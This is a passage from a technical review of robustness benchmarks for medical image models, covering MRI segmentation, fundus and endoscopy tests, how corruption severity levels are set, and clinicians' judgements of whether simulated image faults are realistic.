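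### ROOD-MRI

Boone, Biparva and colleagues (2022), in *ROOD-MRI*, applied the ImageNet-C method to the segmentation of brain scans. The journal NeuroImage published the work as *ROOD-MRI* (2023). It has 11 corruptions at five severity levels and three tasks:

- outlining the hippocampus, a small structure involved in memory (52 test scans);
- outlining the ventricles, the fluid-filled chambers of the brain (132 test scans);
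- outlining white matter lesions, which appear as bright areas and are linked to ageing and vascular disease (159 test scans).

The main network was a U-Net, the usual convolutional design for medical segmentation. The table shows how much each corruption lowered its average Dice score.

| Corruption | What it represents | Hippocampus | Ventricles | Lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rician noise | Scanner noise | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
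| Gamma compression | Different contrast settings | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Gamma expansion | Different contrast settings | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Smoothing | Noise reduction or low resolution | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Bias field | Uneven brightness | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Rotation and shift | Head position | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Elastic distortion | Differences in anatomy, injury | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
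| Lower resolution in all directions | Scanner settings | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Lower resolution in one direction | Thick slices | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Ghosting | Regular movement, such as a heartbeat | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Random motion | Patient movement | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Average | | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

Simulating ghosting and random motion in MRI requires a different method from ordinary blur, which only mixes neighbouring pixels. Each frequency that an MRI scanner measures affects the whole picture, so movement can create repeated outlines far from the part that moved.

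Boone and colleagues therefore convert the clean scan into frequency data. For ghosting, they set every Nth plane of the data to zero, except near the centre, which creates evenly spaced copies of the head. For random motion, they rotate and shift copies of the scan, join segments of the copies' frequency data, and turn the result back into an image. These simulations are more realistic than a smear, but they start from a finished image rather than the scanner's original measurements.

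The benchmark scores both overlap and distance. In terms of true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN), counted in voxels (3D pixels), the Dice score is

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

The paper's version of this formula mistakenly uses true negatives in place of false negatives. The distance score, HD95, measures how far apart the predicted and true areas are. The software finds the distance from each predicted voxel to the nearest true voxel, and from each true voxel to the nearest predicted voxel. It takes the 95th percentile of the distances in each direction and keeps the larger value.

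To combine the severity levels, Boone and colleagues give milder levels more weight, because they expect extreme faults to be less common. If $D_s$ is the average Dice score at level $s$, the loss in the table above is

$$\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \alpha^s \left(D_{\text{clean}} - D_s\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \alpha^s}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{2}{3}$$

Severity level 1 contributes 38% of the score and level 5 only 8%. A companion score averages the Dice values themselves and includes the clean scans as level 0. Neither score needs a baseline network such as AlexNet. Boone and colleagues also track how much scores vary between patients, because this variation usually grew with the average loss.

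### What made the brain models fail?

Noise caused the largest losses. When it rose from level 1 to level 2, the U-Net's average Dice score fell by at least half in all three tasks. On one example slice, the model stopped finding lesions at about that point, although Boone and colleagues say a trained reader could still outline them at level 5.

The same corruption can affect different targets very differently. Gamma compression reduces the contrast between bright areas and increases it between dark ones. It therefore hides lesions, which are bright in the scans used for the lesion task, but barely obscures the ventricles, which are dark in the scans used for the ventricle task.

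The loss from uneven brightness was low, and it could be even lower in practice. Boone and colleagues corrected the brightness of all scans before they added the corruption. A hospital that runs the same correction on incoming scans might remove much of the unevenness before the network receives them.

Some corruptions made the U-Net mark healthy tissue. After smoothing, it labeled parts of the skull as lesions and the sinuses as ventricles. Ghosting sometimes placed a faint copy of the skull beside the ventricles, where lesions often occur, and the U-Net labeled it as a lesion. Boone and colleagues warn that false positives can be harder to catch than missed tissue, because a lesion volume near zero may look suspicious, but false positives can produce a total within the normal range.

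The amount of surrounding anatomy in the network's input also mattered. Three-dimensional scans use a lot of memory, so researchers often train on small cubes cut from them. Boone and colleagues compared networks trained on cubes 96 mm and 32 mm wide. On one patient's scan, both networks outlined the ventricles well, with Dice scores of 0.96 and 0.93. After barely visible motion (level 2) was added, the scores fell to 0.88 for the larger cubes and 0.46 for the smaller ones. When fine detail is lost, the position of a structure within the head may help the network find it.

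Training on corrupted scans helped. A network trained with noise in 10% of its examples became almost fully robust to noise, but only up to the strongest level used in training. Boone and colleagues then mixed all 11 corruptions into training and tested on the same kinds of corruption. The average loss fell from 0.12 to 0.03 for the hippocampus and from 0.13 to 0.03 for the ventricles, but only from 0.18 to 0.08 for lesions. For lesions, the loss under noise fell from 0.45 to 0.06, while the loss under random motion fell only from 0.12 to 0.10.

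Boone and colleagues also compared the U-Net with UNETR, which uses a vision transformer for the first part of the network. Neither model was trained on the corruptions in this experiment. The combined scores in the table include the clean scans and all corruptions.

| Task | Network | Clean Dice | Combined Dice | Combined HD95 (mm) | Empty predictions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | U-Net | 0.86 | 0.79 | 3.0 | 7.4 |
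| Hippocampus | UNETR | 0.87 | 0.81 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Ventricles | U-Net | 0.96 | 0.88 | 5.5 | 7.8 |
| Ventricles | UNETR | 0.97 | 0.91 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Lesions | U-Net | 0.86 | 0.74 | 10.3 | 6.1 |
| Lesions | UNETR | 0.86 | 0.76 | 9.3 | 1.7 |

The differences in combined Dice were modest, but they were larger under individual corruptions. At the strongest smoothing, the U-Net's score for the ventricles was 0.04, while UNETR's stayed above 0.50.

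Boone and colleagues suggest that the transformer averages out more of the noise. Its first layer combines 4,096 voxels at a time, while a typical convolutional filter combines 27. If both averaged their inputs, independent noise would become 64 times weaker in the transformer and about 5 times weaker in the filter. Trained networks don't use simple averages, so this is only a rough guide. The idea fits the MedMNIST-C results, where the vision transformer did especially well under noise.

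### When the answer is an outline

Boone and colleagues apply rotation, shifts and elastic distortion to the reference outlines as well as the scans. They also transform the outlines when they lower the resolution, so a tiny lesion might disappear from both the reference and the scan. Missing it would then not lower the network's score.

Moving the reference is harder in detection tasks, where a model draws a box around each lesion. If an upright box is 40 pixels wide and 10 high and the image rotates by 30 degrees, the smallest upright box that contains the rotated one is about 40 by 29 pixels, nearly three times the original area. The lesion is the same size, so the new reference box includes much more healthy tissue. A tighter box would require the lesion's exact outline, which a detection dataset may not have.

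As corruption worsens, models usually miss small structures first. On one of Boone and colleagues' example scans, the U-Net missed small lesions at levels 2 and 3 of gamma compression, and at level 5 it marked only the centres of the large ones.

An average overlap score can hide such misses. Suppose a patient has one lesion of 1,000 voxels and another of 20, and a network outlines the large one perfectly but misses the small one. The Dice score is

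$$\frac{2 \times 1000}{2 \times 1000 + 0 + 20} = 0.99$$

HD95 does not detect the missed lesion, which makes up only 2% of the true voxels. The 95th percentile excludes those voxels, so the score is a perfect 0. The ordinary Hausdorff distance uses the maximum, so it would reveal the miss, but one stray voxel can also make it very large. It would be simple to also count how many lesions the network found, here one out of two, and how many false lesions it marked.

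If a network marks nothing on a scan, HD95 is infinite, so Boone and colleagues leave that scan out of the average and report the share of these empty predictions separately. A network can therefore get a better average HD95 by failing completely on its hardest scans. The U-Net returned far more empty predictions than UNETR, so the average HD95 probably understates UNETR's advantage.

### Can a model detect its own failures?

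A missed lesion is less dangerous if the software can warn that its outline may be wrong. *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* tested whether models can give this warning, using eight corruptions at five severity levels on MRI scans of 60 simulated patients with and without brain tumours. It compared a U-Net with an Attention U-Net, which adds components that help it give more weight to relevant areas.

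To estimate uncertainty, the study ran the network 30 times on each image with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. For each pixel, it averaged the class probabilities $p_c$ from these runs and calculated the entropy:

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

Entropy is low when the average strongly favours one class and high when it is divided between several. The study averaged entropy over each slice and checked whether it was higher in failed slices, those with a Dice score below 0.65. The last column of the table shows the AUC for this check, where 0.5 is chance and 1 means every failed slice had higher average entropy than every successful one. All corruptions are at level 3.

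| Corruption | U-Net, single run | Attention U-Net, single run | Attention U-Net, 30 runs | Failure detection AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 0.988 | 0.990 | 0.982 | – |
| Gaussian noise | 0.323 | 0.486 | 0.911 | 0.843 |
| Motion blur | 0.962 | 0.962 | 0.948 | 0.252 |
| Defocus blur | 0.958 | 0.958 | 0.948 | 0.109 |
| Low resolution | 0.953 | 0.955 | 0.932 | 0.160 |
| Contrast | 0.393 | 0.241 | 0.205 | 0.992 |
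| Brightness | 0.983 | 0.987 | 0.981 | – |
| Blank patches | 0.898 | 0.900 | 0.793 | 0.293 |
| JPEG compression | 0.985 | 0.988 | 0.980 | – |

The entropy-based warning worked well for noise and contrast. For blur, low resolution and blank patches, the AUC was below 0.5, so the network was usually less uncertain about the slices it got wrong than about those it got right. The blur figures are unreliable because there were few failures, but the study describes blank patches as a case where entropy may rank failures poorly.

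Tumour size may be part of the reason. Uncertainty was highest at tumour edges, and a small tumour has less edge than a large one, so it adds little to the slice's average uncertainty. The network is also more likely to miss a small tumour. Measuring uncertainty only near the predicted tumour might help, but would fail if the network predicted no tumour.

Under noise, the Dice score rose from 0.486 in a single run to 0.911 over 30 runs. The study attributes the increase to averaging, but the single-run score covers all 400 test slices, while the 30-run score covers 120 slices that all contain a tumour. Marking even one pixel on a tumour-free slice can reduce its Dice score to zero, so leaving those slices out may explain part of the increase.

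The comparison between the networks is also less clear than the study suggests. The study reports that the Attention U-Net did better under seven of the eight corruptions, but to three decimal places it did better under five, tied under two and did clearly worse under contrast. Four of its five leads were 0.004 or less.

The corruptions are simpler than ROOD-MRI's. Motion is a linear smear, the noise is Gaussian, and blank patches represent the signal loss that metal implants can cause. Because the corruptions are simple and the patients are artificial, the study is more useful for showing how to test warnings than for judging how well they would work in a hospital.

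*MID* (2026) monitors quality another way, by comparing a batch of new scans and their predicted outlines with a reference set of clean scans and expert outlines. The new scans therefore need no expert outlines. The paper applied three of ROOD-MRI's corruptions (ghosting, Rician noise and random motion) to prostate scans at three severity levels. The method could show that a scanner's images have become harder to segment, but it scores the whole batch, so it cannot identify which patient's outline is wrong.

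The prostate network received two kinds of MRI image, and the test corrupted only one of them. Only one kind could be corrupted in practice if a patient moved during part of the examination, but this test is easier than one that corrupts both.

### Eye photographs

Deng, Zou and colleagues (*SAM-U*, 2023) tested how well the Segment Anything model could segment the optic disc in fundus photographs. The disc is where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the target included the cup, a hollow in its centre. They degraded the photographs with two strengths of Gaussian noise and with a simulation of faults in real fundus photographs. The simulation can produce seven kinds of low-quality image, and they chose the two that looked most different from the originals. The table gives Dice scores for three sizes of the model, each prompted with one box.

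| Model size | Clean | Mild noise | Stronger noise | Fundus faults, type 101 | Fundus faults, type 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.533 | 0.397 | 0.375 | 0.542 | 0.541 |
| Large | 0.739 | 0.700 | 0.659 | 0.679 | 0.684 |
| Huge | 0.691 | 0.685 | 0.665 | 0.596 | 0.589 |

The largest model's score barely changed under mild noise but fell by about 0.1 under the fundus faults. The smallest model showed the opposite pattern, and its score rose slightly under the fundus faults. A test with only Gaussian noise would have made the largest model look more robust than it was.

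Deng and colleagues then gave the model several slightly different boxes and averaged the resulting outlines. This raised the largest model's score from 0.665 to 0.710 under the stronger noise. All the boxes were based on the correct outline, so the result depends on someone having already found the optic disc in the damaged photograph.

The test also treats the optic disc and cup as one object, so a model could do well on it and still outline the cup badly. This matters because doctors compare the sizes of the two when they check for glaucoma.

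### Endoscopy and depth

*SCARED-C* (2024) tests models that estimate depth from a single endoscope image, which could help software work out the distance to tissue during surgery. It applies 16 corruptions at five severity levels to the test images of the existing SCARED dataset. The corruptions include lens distortion, changes in resolution and colour, and specular reflections, the bright spots where the endoscope's light reflects off wet tissue.

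Lens distortion raises the same problem as moving an outline. If the tissue shifts in the image but the depth values do not, a model may lose points for a correct estimate. According to the dataset's description, the reference depths come from the original test set, but there is no mention of adjusting them for distortion. It is therefore worth checking whether the depths line up with the distorted images before using them.

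The dataset belongs to a benchmark called EndoDepth, which combines error, accuracy and robustness into one number, the mean Depth Estimation Robustness Score (mDERS). HyperAI's *Monocular Depth Estimation On Scared C*, an online leaderboard, gives the scores of four models:

| Model | mDERS |
|---|---|
| AF-SfMLearner | 0.3134 |
| MonoViT | 0.2759 |
| Monodepth2 | 0.2608 |
| EndoSfMLearner | 0.2332 |

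AF-SfMLearner and EndoSfMLearner were both developed for endoscopy, yet one ranked first and the other last. As with the mCE, a good score may reflect accuracy on clean images more than robustness.

### Modalities without their own suite

None of the benchmarks covered here is dedicated to chest X-ray, CT, OCT or ultrasound, and none tests lesion detection with bounding boxes. MedMNIST-C has corruption lists for all four modalities, but Di Salvo and colleagues designed it for classification.

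A dedicated ultrasound suite would need to add shadows carefully. Bone and gas block sound and can leave dark areas that hide the tissue behind them, so a shadow is a realistic corruption. But gallstones also cast shadows, which help doctors recognise the stones, so adding a shadow in the wrong place could change the correct diagnosis.

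## How are severity levels set?

Severity levels in a corruption benchmark rank the strength of a single corruption, so level 3 blur is stronger than level 2 blur. But level 3 blur and level 3 noise may do very different amounts of damage unless someone has matched them. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) found this problem even within one benchmark.

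The choice of corruption strengths can change which model ranks first. If a benchmark has strong noise and weak blur, its average score favours models that handle noise well. Designers of medical benchmarks have copied the ImageNet-C settings, chosen new ones for each dataset, or asked doctors to set limits. They could also match severity levels across corruptions by measuring image quality or how much accuracy a model loses.

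### Copying the ImageNet-C settings

The simplest method is to run the ImageNet-C code unchanged. The table shows some of its settings for images at least 65 pixels wide, taken from yamle, a software library with an adapted copy of the code.

| Corruption | What the setting controls | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Standard deviation, as a share of the brightness range | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
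| Shot noise | Photons in a fully bright pixel | 60 | 25 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| Impulse noise | Share of values turned black or white | 3% | 6% | 9% | 17% | 27% |
| Gaussian blur | Standard deviation in pixels | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Defocus blur | Radius in pixels | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Brightness | Amount added, as a share of the range | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Contrast | Share of contrast that remains | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
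| JPEG compression | Quality setting | 25 | 18 | 15 | 10 | 7 |
| Pixelation | Width of the reduced image | 60% | 50% | 40% | 30% | 25% |

The steps between severity levels follow no common rule. Gaussian noise increases by about 50% at each level, brightness rises by a fixed amount, and JPEG quality falls by 7, 3, 5 and then 3 points.

Hendrycks and Dietterich designed these corruptions for colour photographs, and some have odd effects on grey images. The saturation corruption multiplies the strength of the colours, and at levels 4 and 5 it also adds a fixed amount. A grey X-ray stored in three colour channels has zero saturation, so levels 1 to 3 leave it unchanged. Levels 4 and 5 tint it red by lowering both the green and blue channels, by 10% at level 4 and 20% at level 5.

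The settings also have no physical units. *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions*, a version of the code that can be downloaded from PyPI, takes an image of 224 × 224 pixels with values from 0 to 255. It doesn't account for how many millimetres a pixel covers or what tissue density a shade of grey represents.

### Noise and the CT window

The mildest Gaussian noise in the table has a standard deviation of 0.08, or 8% of the display range. This equals 32 Hounsfield units (HU) in a CT window 400 HU wide and 120 HU in a window 1,500 HU wide. At level 5, the standard deviations are 152 and 570 HU.

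If two tissues differ by 16 HU, the noise is twice as large as this difference in the narrow window and 7.5 times as large in the wide one, even though both images count as level 1. Averaging over neighbouring pixels reduces the noise, but seeing the difference equally well in the wide window would take about 14 times as many pixels (3.75²).

A CT benchmark can avoid this by setting the noise in HU. Noise of 32 HU is 0.08 of the narrow window's width and about 0.02 of the wide window's.

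Adding the noise before applying the window is better still. A 400 HU window centred on 40 HU runs from −160 to 240 HU. The air around the patient, at −1000 HU, is so far below this range that it stays black even with 32 HU of noise. Adding noise to the finished 8-bit image instead puts grey specks in that air.

### Blur and image size

A blur with a fixed width in pixels covers more of the body when each pixel is larger. In Rojas-Pizarro and colleagues' chest scans, a pixel measured about 0.61 mm in a 512 × 512 slice. Shrinking the slice to 224 × 224 increases this to about 1.39 mm. The strongest Gaussian blur has a standard deviation of six pixels, which is 3.7 mm in the larger image and 8.4 mm in the smaller one.

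For a round, evenly bright tumour of radius $R$, a Gaussian blur with standard deviation $\sigma$ leaves the following share of the contrast at the tumour's centre:

$$1 - \exp\left(-\frac{R^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The median lung tumour in those scans was 9.8 mm across, so $R$ is 4.9 mm. The table shows how much of the tumour's contrast remains, ignoring any loss from the shrinking itself.

| Level | Blur in pixels | 512 × 512 image | 224 × 224 image |
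|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 100% | 79% |
| 3 | 3 | 97% | 50% |
| 4 | 4 | 87% | 32% |
| 5 | 6 | 59% | 16% |

Level 3 blur barely affects the tumour at full resolution but removes half its contrast in the 224-pixel image. A researcher who moves a benchmark from 224 pixels to full resolution without changing the settings would make the blur much milder, and could wrongly conclude that the higher resolution had made the model more robust.

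The code in yamle partly adjusts blur to image size. At level 5, it uses a blur of 1.5 pixels for images 64 pixels wide and 1 pixel for images 32 pixels wide. But it treats all images wider than 64 pixels alike, so a small thumbnail and a full-size X-ray can receive the same blur in pixels. For CT and MRI, which usually record the pixel size, a benchmark could define blur in millimetres. This is harder for skin photographs because the distance from the camera may be unknown.

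### Choosing settings for each dataset

Di Salvo and colleagues set the corruption strengths in MedMNIST-C separately for each dataset. They report that they carefully reviewed how the five levels could apply to medical images, but they give no rule for what counts as mild or severe. They give one example range, in which the intensity of a brightness increase might run from 1.1 at level 1 to 1.9 at level 5.

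If this intensity is a multiplier, as it is in many image programs, it differs from the brightness corruption in ImageNet-C, which adds a constant. The table compares the two on three shades of grey, where 0 is black and 255 is white.

| Original shade | ImageNet-C, level 1 | ImageNet-C, level 5 | Multiplied by 1.1 | Multiplied by 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 128 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 76 | 178 | 55 | 95 |
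| 150 | 176 | 255 | 165 | 255 |

At level 5, ImageNet-C's brightness corruption turns a black background mid-grey, while multiplying pixel values leaves it black. Neither quite matches a change in the CT window. Moving the window's centre adds a constant to the displayed brightness of tissue inside the window but leaves air black.

Setting severity levels separately for each dataset lets designers account for differences such as those between a dark ultrasound image and a bright tissue slide, but the same corruption at level 3 may then be stronger on one dataset than on another. If a model loses more accuracy on X-rays than on ultrasound, the cause may be harsher X-ray settings.

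The settings also affect training, because the software chooses the strength of each random training corruption uniformly from the range between level 1 and level 5. If the top of that range is unrealistic, the model will also train on unrealistic images.

### Asking experts for the worst plausible image

For OmniCE, the pathology benchmark with physically modelled faults, Huang and colleagues discussed the severity levels with senior pathologists. They set the most severe level of each corruption first, then divided the range into even steps. The steps change the amount of stain for the staining corruption and the area covered by tears for the parallel-tear corruption.

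The pathologists confirmed that images within the chosen range could occur in practice. This rules out absurd settings, but it doesn't guarantee that a pathologist could still make the diagnosis. A real slide can be too pale to read, and the laboratory may then have to prepare another. The check also doesn't establish how common each fault is, so a level 5 fault may be very rare.

Measurements can replace some of this judgement. For example, Schoenpflug and colleagues ran a test with stain settings taken from real slides. This works well for stain, which software can estimate from an image, but would be harder for folds or tears.

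### Why even steps are not equally difficult

Equal steps in a setting can change the image by unequal amounts. In the earlier example, a pixel has a red value of 64, and haematoxylin contributes 1.00 of its total optical density of 1.38. Suppose each level removes another fifth of the original haematoxylin. The red value rises to 78, 96, 117, 143 and 174. The first step changes it by 14 shades and the last by about 32, because brightness depends exponentially on the amount of stain.

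Contrast has a similar problem. If two areas of an image differ by 20 shades, the ImageNet-C contrast settings reduce the difference to 8, 6, 4, 2 and 1. The first four levels are evenly spaced, but going from level 1 to level 2 removes a quarter of the remaining difference, and going from level 3 to level 4 removes half.

The effect on the diagnosis also depends on the lesion. In the blur example, each of the first four levels adds one pixel of blur, but the tumour in the small image loses 21 points of contrast between levels 1 and 2, 29 between levels 2 and 3, and 18 between levels 3 and 4. A smaller tumour would lose most of its contrast at earlier levels, and a larger one at later levels.

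Networks can also fail suddenly, as the U-Net in ROOD-MRI did when noise rose from level 1 to level 2. A score for each level would show such a failure, which an average over five levels could hide.

### Marking diagnostic thresholds

Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *MedQ-Deg*, a benchmark for models that answer questions about medical images, based the levels on whether a doctor could still use the image. They showed three radiologists a continuous range of strengths for each corruption. The radiologists marked two thresholds:

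- Level 1: the features needed for the diagnosis remain intact.
- Level 2: the diagnosis is difficult but still possible.

One method sets severity levels by how usable the image remains to a radiologist. Level 0 is the original image, and at level 2 a radiologist should only just be able to use it. Noise and motion blur need different settings to reach that point, but the level means the same thing for both. Of the methods covered here, this one addresses the mismatch between corruptions most directly.

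However, the thresholds for each type of corruption are the same for every image, so a blur that leaves a large tumour visible may hide a small one. In the example above, level 3 blur in the 224 × 224 image preserves half the contrast of a 9.8 mm tumour, but only 16% of the contrast of a tumour half as wide.

The threshold also depends on the question. A noisy scan may be good enough to identify an organ but not to find a small lesion in it. MedQ-Deg tests 30 different skills, so one threshold is unlikely to suit them all equally well. Radiologists may also choose different thresholds, and Liu and colleagues don't explain in their description of the method how they combined the three opinions.

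To reduce these problems, the radiologists reviewed every corrupted image a second time, together with its question. Liu and colleagues discarded a pair if the corruption had completely removed the features needed for the answer, or if the question was easy to answer without the image. They removed about 8.3% of the pairs, including some with poor questions, so the share removed for excessive corruption is at most that.

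Accuracy usually fell more from level 1 to level 2 than from the clean image to level 1. This makes sense because level 1 should leave the important features intact.

### Matching levels by image quality

Becker and colleagues left the existing levels as they were and measured how strongly each one changes an image. They compared clean and corrupted photographs from COCO, a large collection for training and testing object detectors, using three measures:

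- PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) measures the average squared difference between pixels. A higher value means less damage.
- SSIM (structural similarity) compares brightness, contrast and pattern. The table shows one minus SSIM, so a higher value means more damage.
- LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares how a trained neural network represents the two images. A higher value means more damage.

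The following values are for level 3 of six ImageNet-C corruptions.

| Corruption | PSNR (dB) | 1 − SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 15.8 | 0.027 | 0.513 |
| Gaussian blur | 22.9 | 0.015 | 0.402 |
| Motion blur | 20.2 | 0.038 | 0.364 |
| Contrast | 14.4 | 0.148 | 0.339 |
| JPEG compression | 26.7 | 0.012 | 0.286 |
| Pixelation | 24.5 | 0.008 | 0.227 |

The gap between noise and JPEG compression is 10.9 dB, so the noise has about 12 times the squared error. Even at level 5 (24.4 dB), JPEG compression changes the pixels less than Gaussian noise does at level 1 (22.3 dB).

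The order of the corruptions also depends on the measure. Contrast is the worst of the six by PSNR and SSIM but fourth worst by LPIPS. Matching severity levels with PSNR would therefore produce a different benchmark from matching them with LPIPS. The SSIM losses for noise look surprisingly small and may depend on how the software calculated SSIM.

In some cases a higher level causes less measured damage. For elastic distortion, PSNR is 14.4 dB at level 1 and 12.8 dB at level 2, but about 18 to 19 dB at levels 3 to 5. This may be because, in yamle's code, levels 1 and 2 can move the corners of a central area by up to 10% and 20% of the image width respectively, which shifts or tilts the whole picture. Levels 3 to 5 move the corners by no more than 2%, but distort small areas more sharply. A person can easily recognise a tilted picture, but most of its pixels no longer line up with the original,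 so its PSNR is low.

Corruptions with the same name can also differ in their severity levels. Becker and colleagues compared the Gaussian blur in ImageNet-C with a version from image-quality research and found that the five levels did not match. They also tested an object detector on corruptions from both sources. At the same level, the ImageNet-C corruptions generally lowered its performance more.

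### What the quality measures miss

PSNR is easy to calculate, so its weaknesses are easy to show. For an 8-bit image it is

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\left(\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}\right)$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the clean and corrupted pixels. Brightening every pixel by 25.5 shades gives a PSNR of 20 dB. So does random noise with a standard deviation of 25.5 shades, if no pixel reaches pure black or white. The first change keeps all the detail in the image, while the second can hide a faint lesion.

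PSNR also gives little weight to small areas. Suppose a lung tumour is 16 pixels wide in a 512 × 512 slice and 100 shades brighter than the tissue around it. Erasing it changes about 200 of the 262,144 pixels, so the MSE is 7.7 and the PSNR is about 39 dB. By this measure, removing the tumour does far less damage than the mildest JPEG compression (28.1 dB).

SSIM and LPIPS are better at detecting changes in pattern, but averaging their scores over the whole image can still hide the loss of a small lesion. LPIPS usually uses networks trained on everyday photographs, so it may give too little weight to the textures that matter in a tissue slide.

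Becker and colleagues state that their measures describe the damage to an image but do not predict how hard a task will be. In the surgical video tests, for example, the mildest JPEG compression reduced SAM's performance far more than the mildest Gaussian noise, although the noise had the worse PSNR on COCO photographs.

Designers of medical benchmarks would also need to repeat the measurements on their own images. The effect of a contrast change depends on how much contrast the original image has, so values from street scenes and pets may not apply to X-rays. All three measures also need a clean copy of the same image, so they cannot measure the damage in a real hospital scan that has no clean version.

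### Matching levels by loss of accuracy

Designers could instead adjust each corruption until it lowers a reference model's accuracy by a fixed amount, such as 5 points at level 1 and 10 at level 2. Mu and Gilmer partly followed this approach when they tuned the corruption strengths in MNIST-C, but did not make the corruptions equally harmful.

Severity levels set by a drop in accuracy depend heavily on the reference model. A network trained on noise may not lose 5 points of accuracy until the noise is so strong that a person might be unable to read the image, while a fragile network might lose the same 5 points from a change that nobody would notice.

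How much harm a corruption does at a given strength depends on the task. In ROOD-MRI, gamma compression barely affected the U-Net's outlines of the ventricles but did much more harm to its outlines of lesions. If designers strengthened it until it did as much harm as the other corruptions on the ventricle task, it would probably be far too strong for the lesion task.

This kind of matching also hides which corruptions the reference model handles badly, because every corruption would lower its accuracy by the same amount. The levels would only be useful for comparing other models with the reference model.

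Accuracy is more useful for checking severity levels than for setting them. It can reveal redundant levels, such as the nearly equivalent JPEG levels in the test of SAM on surgical video.

### When the top level hides the diagnosis

The strongest level is the most likely to break label preservation. For example, the level 5 contrast setting reduces the difference between the earlier pair of tissues in the abdomen window from about 12 shades to about 0.6. An 8-bit file stores only whole shades, so it may save both tissues as the same grey. In smooth areas, neither a radiologist nor a network could then tell them apart.

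Shot noise at level 5 leaves each colour channel with only four possible values, because a fully bright pixel receives three photons on average and the code clips anything above full brightness. A pixel of medium brightness has a 22% chance of turning black. Pixelation at level 5 reduces a 224 × 224 image to 56 × 56, so a tumour 7 pixels wide becomes less than 2 pixels wide.

These settings may still work for large objects, since an organ might remain recognisable after a corruption that removes every small lesion inside it. It is therefore safer for designers to set the top level separately for each task and to have experts try to diagnose a sample of the corrupted images before publishing the benchmark. If the experts can't, the designers should lower the top level or remove those images, as Liu and colleagues did.

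Removing unreadable images makes a benchmark less realistic, because hospitals receive some of them. The correct response to such an image is to ask for a new one, but a test of diagnostic accuracy gives no credit for that. A benchmark could keep the unreadable images in a separate set and measure how often a model flags them as too poor for a reliable answer.

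## Which corruptions do clinicians judge realistic?

The word "realistic" can refer to four different properties of a corrupted image:

- **Appearance:** it looks like an image with a real fault.
- **Occurrence:** the fault happens in hospitals.
- **Frequency:** the fault happens often enough to matter.
- **Readability:** a clinician could still make the diagnosis.

A corruption can have one of these properties without the others. Snow never occurs on a chest X-ray, but a radiologist could probably read the lungs through it. A blank X-ray looks exactly like a failed exposure, which does occur, but nobody can diagnose anything from it. Scanner physics can help establish whether a fault occurs, but establishing the other three properties requires clinicians, real flawed images or hospital records.

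### Two expert reviews

Zhang and colleagues showed experts 135 corrupted images from each of their two pathology datasets. They asked the experts whether each image was likely to appear in practice and checked whether the experts could still recognise what it showed.

| Dataset | Images | Likely to occur | Correctly recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCamelyon (lymph node tissue) | 135 | 127 (94%) | 118 (87%) |
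| LocalTCT (cervical cells) | 135 | 130 (96%) | 127 (94%) |

The two columns of results measure different things. At least nine PatchCamelyon images (127 − 118) seemed likely to occur but were too damaged to recognise.

These percentages come from only three original images per dataset, each with nine corruptions at five severity levels. An expert who had seen a mild version of an image might recognise a severe version from memory. Zhang and colleagues don't say how many experts took part, how often they agreed, or whether they knew the correct labels.

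The totals could also hide a serious problem with one corruption or level. Each corruption has only 15 of the 135 images, so if all eight doubtful PatchCamelyon images came from the same corruption, the experts rejected more than half of its images. Level 5 has 27 images, and if the 17 that the experts failed to recognise were all at that level, most level 5 images were unreadable.

The MedQ-Deg review, which removed about 8.3% of the image-question pairs, was much larger. Its three radiologists worked independently and saw the pairs in random order. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues list five reasons for discarding a pair:

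1. The original image was already poor.
2. The image came from the wrong modality.
3. The strongest corruption left nothing to diagnose.
4. The strongest corruption made no visible difference.
5. The corruption has no clinical relevance for that modality.

The fifth reason is a direct judgement of realism, but Liu and colleagues don't say how many pairs failed for that reason, so we can't tell from the 8.3% how many corruptions the radiologists found unrealistic. The figure is also weak evidence of how real the corruptions look. The radiologists had to check that each corruption had the right name and severity, so they knew the damage was artificial.

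MedQ-Deg also includes tissue slides, skin images and endoscopy, which radiologists do not usually read. A pathologist could better judge whether a simulated bubble on a slide looks realistic and whether it hides cells needed for diagnosis.

### Comparisons with real faults

Liu and colleagues also compared 2,000 simulated images with 2,000 real flawed ones. They passed both sets through BiomedCLIP, a network trained on biomedical images and captions, and plotted the results in two dimensions. Real and simulated images from the same modality overlapped, so they concluded that the simulated damage resembles real damage.

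The overlap is weak evidence for that conclusion because the images clustered by modality, so an X-ray may land near other X-rays whatever its quality. Adding clean images to the map would show whether the network was responding to the damage.

Liu and colleagues also found that AI models ranked in nearly the same order on real and simulated flawed images, which supports using the benchmark to rank models. But the models also ranked similarly on clean and corrupted images, so the agreement may mostly reflect their general ability.

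Olsson, Millward and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating rigid head motion artifacts on brain magnitude MRI data*, used scans of 148 people who lay still for one scan and nodded five or ten times during two others. They simulated head movement on the still scans and compared the results with the scans with real movement.

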